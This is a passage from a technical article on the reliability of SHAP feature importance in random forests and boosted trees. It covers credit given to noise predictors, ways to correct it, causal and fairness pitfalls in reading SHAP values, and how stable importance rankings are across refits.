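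An identification number can carry real information, for example if a hospital numbers its patients in order of admission. Loecher tested whether the passenger numbers did by shuffling them. The follow-up paper, Loecher (2023), *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, reports that the SHAP values barely changed, so the importance assigned to the passenger number came from noise. For one passenger, the number had the second-largest SHAP value of the four predictors, and ticket class had the smallest.

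Loecher notes that the credit correctly describes the forest and is a bias only if the reader wants to know what affected survival.

### Why held-out rows are not enough

Researchers usually check for overfitting by evaluating a model on rows it has not seen. This works for prediction error but not for mean absolute SHAP values, because their formula does not contain the outcome. In the example with six patients, a new patient with a low laboratory value also gets a SHAP value of +0.5, and one with a higher value gets −0.25. If a third of new patients have low values, the mean absolute SHAP value is again 0.33.

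Multiplying each SHAP value by the patient's outcome before averaging makes the score depend on the outcome again. For the six training patients, the products add up to 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, which equals the gain of the split, so weighting on the training rows still credits the irrelevant predictor. Among new patients, the outcome is equally common on both sides of the threshold, so the positive and negative products cancel on average. A predictor with a real effect keeps a positive score because its SHAP values tend to be higher for patients who have the outcome.

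Loecher found the same in the Titanic data. The passenger number kept its importance when the SHAP values came only from out-of-bag rows, the passengers a given tree had not trained on. Multiplying these values by survival removed that importance.

Held-out rows help a little on their own in random forests. Loecher simulated 1,000 rows with 50 independent predictors that had between 2 and 51 distinct values. The five relevant predictors were all among the ten with the fewest values. The probability that a relevant predictor outranked an irrelevant one (the AUC) was 0.56 with SHAP values from training rows and 0.73 with those from out-of-bag rows. One likely reason for the difference is that a deep tree puts a training row in a small leaf whose value partly comes from that row's own outcome, which makes the row's SHAP values larger.

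Sun tested weighting each tree's attributions by the residuals on held-out rows in boosted trees built with XGBoost. One test used a simulation like Loecher's, and the other used 80 measurements from the fruit fly genome, with the irrelevant ones shuffled. Each test was run once with a numerical outcome and once with a yes-or-no outcome. The weighted scores separated relevant from irrelevant predictors better than mean absolute SHAP values in three of the four tasks, and the results of the fourth were too noisy to show a difference.

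Sun also tried a simpler method, which adds up each predictor's attributions over all trees and multiplies the total by the outcome, but it did worse. The better method needs separate SHAP values for each tree, which takes extra programming. Sun deliberately made the signal very weak, so its advantage may be smaller in data with strong predictors.

### How large the problem is in boosted trees

Random forests usually grow deep trees, while boosted trees are often shallow, so results from one do not automatically apply to the other. Adler and Painsky (2022), in *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection*, tested boosted models with 100 trees of depth 3. They simulated 6,000 rows with one continuous predictor and four categorical ones, which had 10, 20, 50 and 100 categories. Only the predictor with 10 categories mattered: the outcome had a probability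 of 70% in half of its categories and 30% in the others. Over 100 repetitions, this predictor received the following average shares of the total importance:

| Measure | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (for CatBoost, its similar default measure) | 42% | 91% |
| SHAP | 55.3% | 90.0% |
| Permutation importance on held-out rows | 95.4% | 99.4% |

Even with thousands of rows and a strong effect, almost half of LightGBM's SHAP importance went to noise. CatBoost did much better, probably because it codes each row's category without using that row's own outcome. Adler and Painsky left out XGBoost because converting each category to a separate column would have taken too long.

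They found a similar pattern in real data on 32,769 employee requests for access to company resources. The resource ID, which had 7,518 different values, had high importance in the LightGBM model, but the model predicted better without it.

Irrelevant predictors can rank high for reasons other than having many categories. Dunn and colleagues compared XGBoost with single decision trees. When they doubled the standard deviation of the noise, XGBoost gave each of the three irrelevant predictors about 10.6% of the SHAP importance, even with 5,000 rows. It gave the two weaker real predictors 14.5% and 11.5%, so the weaker of them was hardly distinguishable from the irrelevant ones. Single trees, including the company's own optimal trees, gave each irrelevant predictor less than 0.1%.

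The single trees had an advantage in this test because a single tree had also generated the outcomes. In another experiment, Dunn and colleagues rounded some predictors to between 2 and 20 distinct values. Predictors with more distinct values did not tend to get higher SHAP values, but irrelevant predictors still got nonzero ones. A boosted model can therefore also fit noise in ordinary numerical predictors.

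### Changing how the trees choose splits

Some researchers change the training algorithm so that less noise gets into the model. Adler and Painsky's program divides the rows at each split into five parts. It finds each predictor's best split on four parts, tests it on the fifth, and rotates the parts. The program uses the predictor with the best average test result, and stops growing the branch if no predictor helps. With this method, the relevant predictor received 99.5% of the gain in the simulation. Adler and Painsky report SHAP values only for LightGBM and CatBoost, not for their own program. SHAP rankings would probably improve as much, but this has not been tested.

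Zhang and colleagues divide the training data into three equal sets. They use the first to find each predictor's best threshold, the second to choose a predictor, and the third to decide whether to split at all. On 60 datasets, their program had an average accuracy rank of 1.72, compared with 2.43 for CatBoost, 2.85 for LightGBM and 3.00 for XGBoost.

Zhang and colleagues also developed a version of gain that averages zero for irrelevant predictors. On 14 datasets with more than 30 predictors, they retrained the model using only the top 10%, 20% or 30% of predictors. Selecting predictors by the corrected gain led to better predictions on average than selecting them by SHAP values. They computed the importance scores on the training set, so the comparison does not cover outcome-weighted SHAP values from held-out rows.

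### Correcting the SHAP values afterwards

Researchers who want to keep their usual software can correct the SHAP values instead. One option is to compute out-of-fold SHAP values, using cross-validation so that each patient's values come from a model that did not train on that patient. This uses every row, but the mean absolute values still include credit for noise, for the same reason as on any held-out rows. Any two models in five-fold cross-validation also share three-quarters of their training rows, so they can learn the same chance patterns. Out-of-fold values are therefore most useful when combined with outcome weighting.

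Loecher's 2023 paper proposes shrunken SHAP values, which rely on the fact that chance patterns rarely repeat in new data:

1. Split the rows into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. For the rows in one half, compute SHAP values from both models. One model trained on these rows and the other did not.
3. For each predictor, fit a straight line that predicts the out-of-sample SHAP values from the in-sample ones.
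4. Multiply the in-sample values by the slope of the line.

In a simulation with 240 rows and one relevant predictor, the in-sample SHAP values explained 91% of the variance in the out-of-sample SHAP values for that predictor and at most 5% for each of the others. The regression slopes for the irrelevant predictors were close to zero, so most of their credit disappeared.

The predictors in Loecher's simulations were independent. If two predictors are nearly copies of each other, such as tumour perimeter and area, one model might use perimeter and the other area. The slope for perimeter would then be low even though perimeter is informative, and shrinking would understate its importance.

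Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, proposed a correction that needs only one model. It lowers credit that depends on leaves with few training rows. If a leaf contains $N$ rows and $n$ of them have the outcome, it predicts $n/N$. Adding $m$ imaginary patients with unknown outcomes could move the prediction anywhere in the range

$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\ \frac{n+m}{N+m}\right].$$

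Adding two imaginary patients to a leaf with 2 outcomes among 5 rows gives an outcome rate between 0.29, if neither has the outcome, and 0.57, if both do. Adding them to a leaf with 200 outcomes among 500 rows gives a rate between 0.398 and 0.402.

The user chooses the total number of imaginary patients. The algorithm then places them in the leaves where they change a SHAP value most, which gives a lower and an upper limit for that value. To rank the predictors, Zhu and colleagues take the smallest absolute value within each interval and average it over patients. The intervals can also show which parts of an explanation are fragile. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, the intervals for glucose and BMI overlapped, so their order was uncertain, but both clearly ranked above age.

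Zhu and colleagues repeated Loecher's simulation with 50 predictors, and the methods came out in a different order:

| Random forest, AUC for relevant predictors | Loecher (2023) | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP values | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Out-of-bag SHAP values | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Shrunken SHAP values | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Lower limits of the intervals | – | 0.83 |
| Repetitions | 100 | 5 |

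With only five repetitions, differences of a few hundredths could be chance, so the interval method's gain of 0.01 is not a strong reason to use it for removing noise. Loecher let the trees grow until leaves could contain a single row. Larger leaves would explain why ordinary SHAP values did better in the newer study and needed less correction.

Sun's outcome weighting is the only correction to SHAP values described here with evidence from boosted trees. Loecher tested shrinking only on random forests, and Zhu and colleagues tested intervals on single trees and random forests. Shrinking needs only SHAP values from two models, so it could be applied to boosted trees without changes. The interval formula would need adapting, because a leaf in a boosted classifier contains a correction to the log-odds instead of a share of patients.

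### Adding noise columns

A simpler check is to add columns of random noise to the data, retrain the model and see where those columns rank. If a real predictor ranks below them, its rank is no evidence that it matters.

The noise columns should resemble the real ones. A column of random normal numbers is a poor comparison for a hospital code with 100 categories, since LightGBM can fit far more noise with the code. Shuffled copies of the real predictors solve this, because each copy has the same values as the original but no relationship with the outcome.

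Outranking a single noise column is weak evidence that a predictor is relevant, because an irrelevant predictor has a 50% chance of outranking one noise column of the same kind. Its chance of outranking all of 19 such columns is 5%, so in a dataset with 40 irrelevant predictors, about two would still do so. Repeating the check with new shuffles and seeds makes the result less dependent on one random draw.

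Noise columns also change the model they are meant to test, because they compete with the original predictors for splits. In a small study, a weak but relevant predictor can rank below the noise columns, so failing the check does not prove that a predictor is irrelevant.

The check can also miss irrelevant predictors that are correlated with relevant ones. Shuffling a column on its own breaks its correlations with the other predictors, so the shuffled copy can get credit only by chance. The original can also get credit when the model uses it in place of a relevant predictor, so it may rank well above every shuffled copy.

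## Proxies, causes and what-if readings

A predictor that outranks every noise column probably carries information about the outcome, but changing it may not change the outcome. Boosted trees use any column that improves the prediction, including columns that record effects of the outcome or of its causes. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, warns on the SHAP project's own documentation site that SHAP makes a model's correlations visible but does not make them causal.

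### Four ways to rank high

There are four common reasons why a high-ranked predictor may be the wrong thing to change. In the diagrams below, an arrow means "affects".

| Reason | Clinical example | Social example |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor stands in for an unmeasured cause | frailty → fall-risk assessment; frailty → heart attack | parents' interest in reading → books at home; parents' interest in reading → child's grades |
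| It records a decision about the person | breathing trouble → doctor orders a chest X-ray; breathing trouble → diagnosis of lung disease | low interest in a product → seller offers a discount; low interest → customer leaves |
| It lies between a cause and the outcome | smoking → poor lung function → hospital admission | parents' income → school attended → adult earnings |
| It is a consequence of the outcome | high blood pressure → blood-pressure drugs | job loss → claim for unemployment benefit |

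A predictor that records a decision can mislead readers about the direction of that decision's effect as well as its size. For example, a discount may persuade some customers to stay, but customers who receive one leave more often because sellers offer discounts to those they expect to lose.

An intermediate variable such as lung function is itself a cause of the outcome, but SHAP values may attribute to it the effect of an earlier cause that acts through it.

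Using a consequence of the outcome as a predictor causes leakage, meaning that the data contain information nobody would have at the time of the prediction. A model that predicts job loss from benefit claims looks accurate on old records, but it cannot give advance warning because the claim comes after the job loss.

### Traces in health records

In *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, Grout, Gupta and colleagues (2024) came across several of these problems. They used United States health records to predict who would develop diabetes, hypertension or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or have a heart attack, within three years. Their model was a neural network, and they ranked each predictor by the sum of its SHAP values over 5,000 patients. The problems came from the records, so boosted trees trained on the same data could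 have them too.

A fall-risk assessment was among the top predictors of heart attack. Grout and colleagues think it may have been a proxy for old age and frailty, though they did not test this. The model already had each patient's age, so frailty seems more likely. Chest X-rays ranked high for COPD, perhaps because doctors order them for patients they already suspect have lung problems. Doing fewer assessments or X-rays would not prevent heart attacks or COPD.

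In the first hypertension model, some blood-pressure drugs had high SHAP values. The team had meant to exclude patients who took these drugs without a recorded diagnosis, but some remained in the data because of alternative spellings, coding errors and missing links. Many of these patients probably had hypertension already. After the team removed them and retrained the model, the validation AUC fell from 0.924 to 0.922. Such a small change suggests that the accuracy figures alone would hardly have revealed the error, which was clearly visible in the SHAP ranking.

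The final rankings are weaker evidence about disease because they agree with medical knowledge partly as a result of how the team trained the models. A clinician reviewed each ranking and suggested changes to the training, and the team retrained the models until the clinician was satisfied.

A proxy can also stop working when practice changes. If a hospital began to assess every patient's fall risk on admission, having an assessment on record would no longer distinguish frail patients from others.

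### A simulation with known effects

Dillon and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service and trained XGBoost to predict who would renew. The model had eight predictors. It did not have two variables that also affected renewal: how much a customer needed the product and how many bugs the customer had run into. Discounts, advertising spending and reported bugs had the longest bars in the SHAP chart, and all three would have misled a manager:

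| Predictor | Pattern in the model | True effect on renewal | Source of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | lowers predicted renewal | small increase | sales staff give larger discounts to customers with little need |
| Advertising spending | raises predicted renewal | none | spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal |
| Bugs reported | raises predicted renewal | none | customers who need the product report more bugs and renew more often |

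Advertising was misleading even without an unmeasured cause. Usage and upgrades were both in the data, but the trees could use advertising as a summary of the two, as they do with other correlated predictors.

The model did capture the effect of the regional economy well, because the economy was unrelated to the other predictors and to the two missing variables. Dillon and colleagues note that such independence is uncommon outside experiments. They built the simulation to show these failures, so it does not indicate how often real rankings fail this way. The same model could still forecast revenue well, as long as customers and sales staff kept behaving as before.

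*Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* (Komatsu, 2026), a medical review, recommends treating such findings as hypotheses and validating them on independent data. This can show that a pattern arose by chance, but a proxy often replicates as well as a cause does. If staff in a second hospital also assess mainly frail patients, the fall-risk assessment will predict heart attacks there too.

### When an intermediate variable takes the credit

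Suppose half of all people smoke. Smoking raises the share of people with poor lung function from 20% to 80%. The risk of hospital admission is 30% with poor lung function and 10% without it, whether or not the person smokes. Half of all people live alone, which is unrelated to smoking and lung function and adds 2 percentage points to the risk.

A model that has learned these risks exactly doesn't use smoking at all. The marginal SHAP values then give this ranking:

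| Predictor | Mean absolute SHAP value (points) | Effect on average risk (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor lung function | 10 | 20 |
| Living alone | 1 | 2 |
| Smoking | 0 | 12 |

Ignoring the effect of living alone, smokers have an average risk of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26%. Had they never smoked, it would be 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14%. Smoking therefore raises their risk by 12 percentage points, six times the effect of living alone, but ranks below living alone. The SHAP values are correct, because smoking status adds nothing to the prediction once lung function is known.

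If the researcher removes lung function and refits the model, smoking's mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0 to 6 points. Dillon and colleagues made a similar comparison in a simulation where sales calls affected renewal partly by leading to further interactions with the customer. In the full model, most of the credit went to the interactions. A model with sales calls as its only predictor came closer to the true effect.

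Removing lung function from the model is right only because smoking affects it. If lung function instead affected both smoking and admission, removing it would make smoking look more harmful than it is.

### Why a SHAP value does not answer a what-if question

Even for a reader who cares only about the model, SHAP values do not generally show how a prediction would change if an input changed. Grout and colleagues nevertheless describe their SHAP values as the change in the prediction if one entry were removed from the patient's record.

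Four hypothetical models predict risk from age alone, in a population where ages 40, 50, 60 and 70 are equally common. With one predictor, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction.

| Model | Risk at 40 | Risk at 50 | Risk at 60 | Risk at 70 | SHAP value at 50 | Change from 50 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 | +10 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 | −10 |
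| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | −10 | +10 |

A 50-year-old has the same SHAP value under models A, B and C, but being ten years older would raise the predicted risk in one model, lower it in another and leave it unchanged in the third. Models A and D make the same predictions at every age up to 60, but they give the 50-year-old different SHAP values because their predictions differ for people aged 70.

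Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Suppose someone sees only the attribution of one predictor for one row, and has to decide whether the model's output rises or falls as that predictor increases nearby. Let specificity be the lowest probability of recognising a rising model, over all such models in the class, and let sensitivity be the same for falling models. Then every decision rule satisfies

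$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule does better than guessing in the worst case. The same holds for any other pair of local behaviours, such as "changes" and "stays flat".

The theorem covers attributions that add up to the prediction minus the average and that, in an additive model, depend only on the predictor's own term. Marginal SHAP values meet both conditions. The theorem also requires some background data outside the neighbourhood and a class of models flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. The proof adjusts the predictions far from the row until the attribution reaches any desired value. Model D differs from model A by this kind of adjustment.

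Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem as stated does not cover boosted trees, because their predictions are step functions, but a small tree can represent each of the four models in the table.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that half of all what-if readings are wrong in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained neural networks, ten on each of eight datasets. They used SHAP to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP's accuracy was close to that of guessing in almost all of these tests. They did not test boosted trees, so the error rate for those is unknown.

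Such readings appear in medical research. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials. The study concluded that criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival hazard ratio. Models A and B show why a value of zero does not justify that conclusion.

### Dependence plots and interactions

*InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that these impossibility results use SHAP values at a single point to answer a question about a whole neighbourhood. It argues that SHAP values over a range of inputs answer the question easily, and that SHAP's real weakness is how it handles interactions. The objection is right for the four models above, because a dependence plot of the SHAP values at all four ages would show that A rises between 50 and 60 and that B falls.

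When predictors interact, even a plot of SHAP values against a predictor's values can mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model of heart disease. Across one patient and the 50 most similar patients, the SHAP value of age rose with age. But increasing this patient's age while keeping the other inputs fixed lowered the predicted risk.

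A smaller example shows how this can happen. Let age group and angina be independent, with all four combinations equally common:

| Patient | Predicted risk | SHAP value of age | SHAP value of angina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no angina | 20 | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| Older, no angina | 10 | +2.5 | −22.5 |
| Younger, angina | 20 | −17.5 | +7.5 |
| Older, angina | 70 | +17.5 | +22.5 |

Older patients have higher SHAP values for age than younger ones, whether or not they have angina. But for a patient without angina, changing "younger" to "older" lowers the prediction by 10 points. The SHAP value of age rises by 5, but that of angina falls by 15, and a plot for age does not show the fall.

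In an additive model, the dependence plot shows the predictor's own curve and gives the exact what-if answer. For other models, Günther and colleagues propose varying age for every patient in a neighbourhood and drawing the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction as a band on the plot. The plot can be read as an approximate what-if answer for those patients only when the band is narrow.

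Changing the input and running the model again is simpler still, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this. For boosted trees, it can show every prediction the model would make for one patient as one predictor varies, though not how changing that predictor would affect the patient. The prediction changes only at the trees' thresholds for that predictor, so it is enough to try one value in each interval between thresholds and one beyond each end.

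### Leaving out a sensitive attribute

Organisations sometimes remove race or sex from a model's inputs to keep it from discriminating. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this naive because other columns can encode the missing attribute. Grout and colleagues, for example, predicted patients' recorded gender with 98% accuracy from the rest of their records. They predicted race less accurately, but still better than chance.

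Even if the protected attribute stays in the data, its SHAP values cannot show whether predictions are independent of it. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposes treating a mean absolute SHAP value near zero as a sign of independence. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in *Beyond Demographic Parity*. A predictor takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, the protected attribute is its square, and a linear model uses only the predictor. The attribute's marginal and conditional SHAP values are zero in every row. Yet the predictions are not independent of the attribute, because people whose attribute is 4 get the highest and lowest predictions and people whose attribute is 1 get the ones in between.

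Ter-Minassian and colleagues also point out that in an all-male cohort, the marginal SHAP value of sex is zero for everyone, even if the model's predictions would rule out treatment for any woman. A zero is therefore necessary but not sufficient for predictions to stay the same when the recorded sex changes.

Mougan and colleagues look at the SHAP values of the other predictors instead:

1. Train the model, then compute SHAP values on held-out rows, leaving out the protected attribute.
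2. Train a second model to predict the attribute from those SHAP values.
3. Measure the second model's AUC on further held-out rows. An AUC clearly above 0.5 means that the SHAP values differ between groups.

In an XGBoost model of income in United States census data, SHAP values distinguished racial groups better than the predictions alone did, and education contributed strongly to the difference. SHAP values can reveal more because opposite differences may cancel out in the prediction. For example, one group might gain 5 points from education and lose 5 for place of residence, while another has the reverse.

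Mougan and colleagues regard any difference in SHAP values between groups as unequal treatment. This is debatable because, in an additive model, two people with the same inputs get the same SHAP values whatever their race. The test will still detect a difference if one group has more schooling on average and the model uses schooling. It is good at finding the columns through which group differences affect the predictions, but it doesn't establish whether schooling is a fair basis for the decision.

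### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, build causal assumptions into the rule for absent predictors:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

The $do$ notation means that someone sets the known predictors to the patient's values instead of observing them. Setting a predictor changes its consequences but not its causes, whereas the conditional rule changes both and the marginal rule changes neither.

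Again ignoring whether the patient lives alone, suppose a smoker with poor lung function has a predicted risk of 30%, compared with an average of 20%. Knowing only that the patient smokes raises the expected risk to 26%, while knowing only that they have poor lung function raises it to 30%. Averaging over the two orders in which the predictors can be added gives smoking [(26 − 20) + (30 − 30)] / 2 = 3 points and lung function 7. The marginal values are 0 for smoking and 10 for lung function.

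This result depends on smoking being the cause of poor lung function. Heskes and colleagues compare four causal diagrams that fit exactly the same data on two predictors. Applied to the smoker, they give smoking the following credit:

| Assumed diagram | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking affects lung function | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Lung function affects smoking | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A third variable affects both | 0 | 3 | 0 |
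| Each affects the other | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Data from any number of patients would not show which row is right, because all four diagrams imply the same frequencies. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as which variable came first or how staff decide whom to assess.

Bucur (2025) describes later work that uses the DirectLiNGAM algorithm to learn the causal diagram from data. The algorithm assumes linear effects, noise that is not normally distributed and no hidden common causes, so part of the causal knowledge still has to come from outside the data.

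In Heskes and colleagues' method, the researcher can supply a rough causal order of groups of predictors instead of a complete causal diagram. The researcher also states, for each group, whether its members are correlated because of a common cause or because they affect one another. The method must also estimate how the predictors are distributed given one another, which makes it slower than computing marginal values.

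One test of causal Shapley values used an XGBoost model of bicycle rentals and assumed that season affects weather. On two days at about 13 degrees, one in October and one in December, the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal Shapley values also gave some credit to the season, so their explanations differed between the cool autumn day and the mild winter one.

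Causal Shapley values divide a prediction among the predictors, so they do not estimate effect size. Smoking gets +3 points for smokers and −3 for non-smokers, a difference of 6, although its total effect is 12. The other half of the effect goes to lung function because the calculation averages over both orders in which the two predictors can be added. An asymmetric version that always adds causes first gives smoking +6 and −6, a difference of 12, which matches the total effect.

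The method also leaves the fitted model unchanged. If the trees use the number of reported bugs as a stand-in for a customer's need, setting that number to a different value still changes the prediction, so the predictor gets credit. Ter-Minassian and colleagues favour causality-based Shapley values for justifying clinical decisions, but they warn that an incorrect causal diagram can force the explanation to agree with it.

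### Estimating an effect directly

A researcher who wants to know what would happen to the outcome can estimate that effect without SHAP values. Dillon and colleagues recommend double machine learning, which can use boosted trees for its first two steps:

1. Predict the variable of interest, $D$, from its possible confounders. These are variables that may affect both $D$ and the outcome.
2. Predict the outcome, $Y$, from the same confounders.
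3. Regress what is left of $Y$ on what is left of $D$.

With $\tilde D$ and $\tilde Y$ for the two sets of residuals, a simple linear version of the third step gives the estimate

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum\tilde D\,\tilde Y}{\sum\tilde D^2}.$$

This is the average change in the outcome per unit of $D$, and it comes with a standard error. The method requires measurements of all the important confounders and some variation in $D$ that those confounders do not explain.

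In the subscription data, the method correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewal (P = 0.85). But it estimated that discounts had a large negative effect, when the true effect was small and positive. The discount estimate was wrong because the customer's need for the product affected both discounts and renewal but was missing from the data. The data did include the confounders of advertising.

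Which variables to control for depends on the causal diagram. In the example, smoking acts only through lung function, so controlling for lung function would reduce the estimated effect of smoking to zero. Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to control for a variable when in doubt, because wrongly omitting one tends to produce an effect that does not exist, while wrongly including one tends to hide or split an effect. A variable that is a consequence of two others is an exception. For example, if either of two unrelated diseases can put someone in hospital, an analysis that controls for admission may find a link between the diseases.

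When an important confounder is unmeasured, a randomised experiment is the most reliable solution. Without one, researchers can sometimes use a partly random or abrupt difference in who gets treated. For example, if a clinic prescribes a drug only to patients above a certain blood pressure, researchers can compare patients just above the limit with those just below it.

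## How much rankings change when the model is refitted

Even a researcher who makes no causal claim, and only wants to know which measurements are informative, needs a ranking that stays similar when the model is refitted. If a different random seed, other patients from the same clinics or slightly deeper trees would have put a different predictor first, the published ranking is weak evidence of which measurements best predict the outcome.

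### Four sources of change

Rankings change between refits for four main reasons. To measure the effect of one, the researcher varies it and holds the other three fixed, along with the background data and the patients whose SHAP values are averaged.

| Source | What to vary | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | the seed, with row or column subsampling switched on | training rows, settings |
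| Sample of rows | the training rows | settings, seed |
| Tuning settings | tree depth, learning rate and so on, among models with similar held-out error | training rows, seed |
| Type of model | boosted trees, random forest, regression | training rows, output scale, kind of SHAP value |

*With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026), a study of how similar mixtures of smells are, isolates the effect of the seed, though on accuracy and not on SHAP values. It retrained XGBoost with five seeds on the same five splits of the data. Two sets of predictors had almost equal average correlations with the outcome, 0.7877 and 0.7879, and the set that did better changed from seed to seed. The study warns that the test leaves out the effect of new splits, and that its 25 fits do not amount to 25 independent datasets.

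Refitting with the same seed does not always produce exactly the same model. According to XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions*, results can differ slightly between runs because of multi-threading and the order in which the program adds up numbers. According to the documentation of H2O, another program for boosting trees, using different validation rows for early stopping can also lead to slightly different models, because those rows determine when training stops.

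When the rows change under a fixed seed, the seed still influences the rankings, because the same random draws now pick different patients. Caraker and colleagues avoided this by switching off row subsampling. They trained 50 models on different random 80% subsets of the data and found 45 pairs of predictors with a flip rate above 10%. When they kept the rows and changed only the seed, with subsampling on, they found 67 such pairs. They describe the instability from new rows as comparable or greater, but these counts do not support that.

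Tuning can change the ranking through first-mover bias, because models with similar error may rely on different members of a correlated group. Caraker and colleagues tried 27 combinations of learning rate, depth and number of trees on simulated groups of correlated predictors, and none brought the flip rate below 38.7%.

Class imbalance and missing values, both common in clinical data, made the seed matter more in the simulations. The number of unstable correlated pairs rose from 7 of 20 with equal numbers of cases and controls to all 20 with five controls per case. In another simulation, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 of 20 to all 20.

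Recomputing the SHAP values of one fitted model does not test any of the four sources. Path-dependent TreeSHAP returns the same values every time, and so does the marginal version if the background data are unchanged. Changing the background sample shows only the sampling error it introduces, and changing the patients shows only how the average depends on which patients are included. A confidence interval from resampling the rows of a table of SHAP values has the same limit, because the trees stay fixed. If the trees happen to use tumour perimeter where another refit would have used area, every recalculation will favour perimeter.

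### Three measures of agreement

Spearman correlation compares two whole rankings. If predictor $i$ has rank $a_i$ in one refit and $b_i$ in the other, and there are $M$ predictors and no ties, it equals

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i(a_i-b_i)^2}{M(M^2-1)}.$$

Rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Top-k overlap is the number of predictors in the first $k$ places of both lists, divided by the number in the first $k$ places of either. The flip rate for two predictors is the share of refits in which they appear in the less common of their two orders.

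Suppose four refits of a model rank six predictors as follows:

| | Refit 1 | Refit 2 | Refit 3 | Refit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Creatinine | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Urea | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Blood pressure | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| BMI | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Smoking | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

- **Spearman correlation.** Between refits 2 and 3, the squared differences in rank add up to 0 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. The average over all six pairs of refits is 0.90.
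- **Top-3 overlap.** Refits 1, 2 and 4 have the same top three. Refit 3 has blood pressure in place of urea, so it shares two predictors out of four with each of the others, an overlap of 0.5. The average is 0.75.
- **Flip rate.** Creatinine and urea change places in one refit of four (25%), as do urea and blood pressure. BMI and smoking are in each order twice (50%). The other 12 pairs never change.

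Only the flip rate shows that the order of BMI and smoking is arbitrary. The overlap of 0.75 is also less impressive than it looks, because two random orders of six predictors have an average top-3 overlap of 0.37. For the top five of 47 predictors, the average for random orders is only 0.06.

Some published flip rates exceed 50% because they are defined differently, as the share of pairs of refits that rank the two predictors in opposite orders. By that definition, BMI and smoking flip in four of six pairs, or 67%. Caraker and colleagues use both definitions, so readers have to check which one a figure uses.

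A few refits can easily miss a pair of predictors whose order is unstable. If the order flips in 20% of refits on average, five refits will all show the same order about a third of the time. Caraker and colleagues calculate that 20 refits have a 79% chance of showing at least three flips for such a pair, and a 32% chance if the true flip rate is 10%.

### The whole list and the top of the list

Spearman correlation gives every place in the list equal weight, so it can be high when the top predictors have changed and low when they have not. If the first five of 47 predictors trade places with the next five, the top-5 overlap drops to zero, but the correlation is still 0.99 because the other 37 predictors have not moved. If the first five stay in place and the remaining 42 are shuffled, the top-5 overlap is 1, but the correlation averages only 0.29.

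*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) shows both patterns in real data. The study predicted whether each of 5,964 shipments of medicines and other health supplies went by air or by truck or ship. Of the 47 predictors, 43 were yes-or-no columns for the destination country or the product group. For each model, the study computed SHAP rankings with 20 seeds and compared all 190 pairs.

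Logistic regression was the most stable over the whole list, with an average correlation of 0.917. The two tree ensembles, boosted trees and a random forest, averaged 0.76 to 0.79. The trees did well at the top of the list, where the average top-5 overlap was 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.76 for the random forest, against 0.38 for one of the neural networks. Two lists that share four of their top five predictors have an overlap of 0.67, and two that share three have an overlap of 0.43. The boosted trees therefore usually kept four or five of their top five predictors, while the neural network more often kept two or three.

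Balfaqih and Arief attribute the trees' lower correlation over the whole list to the many predictors with almost no importance, whose order is mostly noise. Fourteen of the 38 countries had fewer than 20 shipments each, so their columns could hardly have stable ranks.

Changing the seed also changed which shipments were in the training data, and the SHAP values were sampled estimates for 100 test shipments with 25 background rows, not exact TreeSHAP values. Both add variation, so 0.80 may understate how stable boosted-tree rankings are when only the seed changes.

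Correlations between whole rankings can also be very high. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports average correlations across seeds of 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network on elite football data. These averages do not show whether the top few predictors kept their ranks.

### Models with similar accuracy

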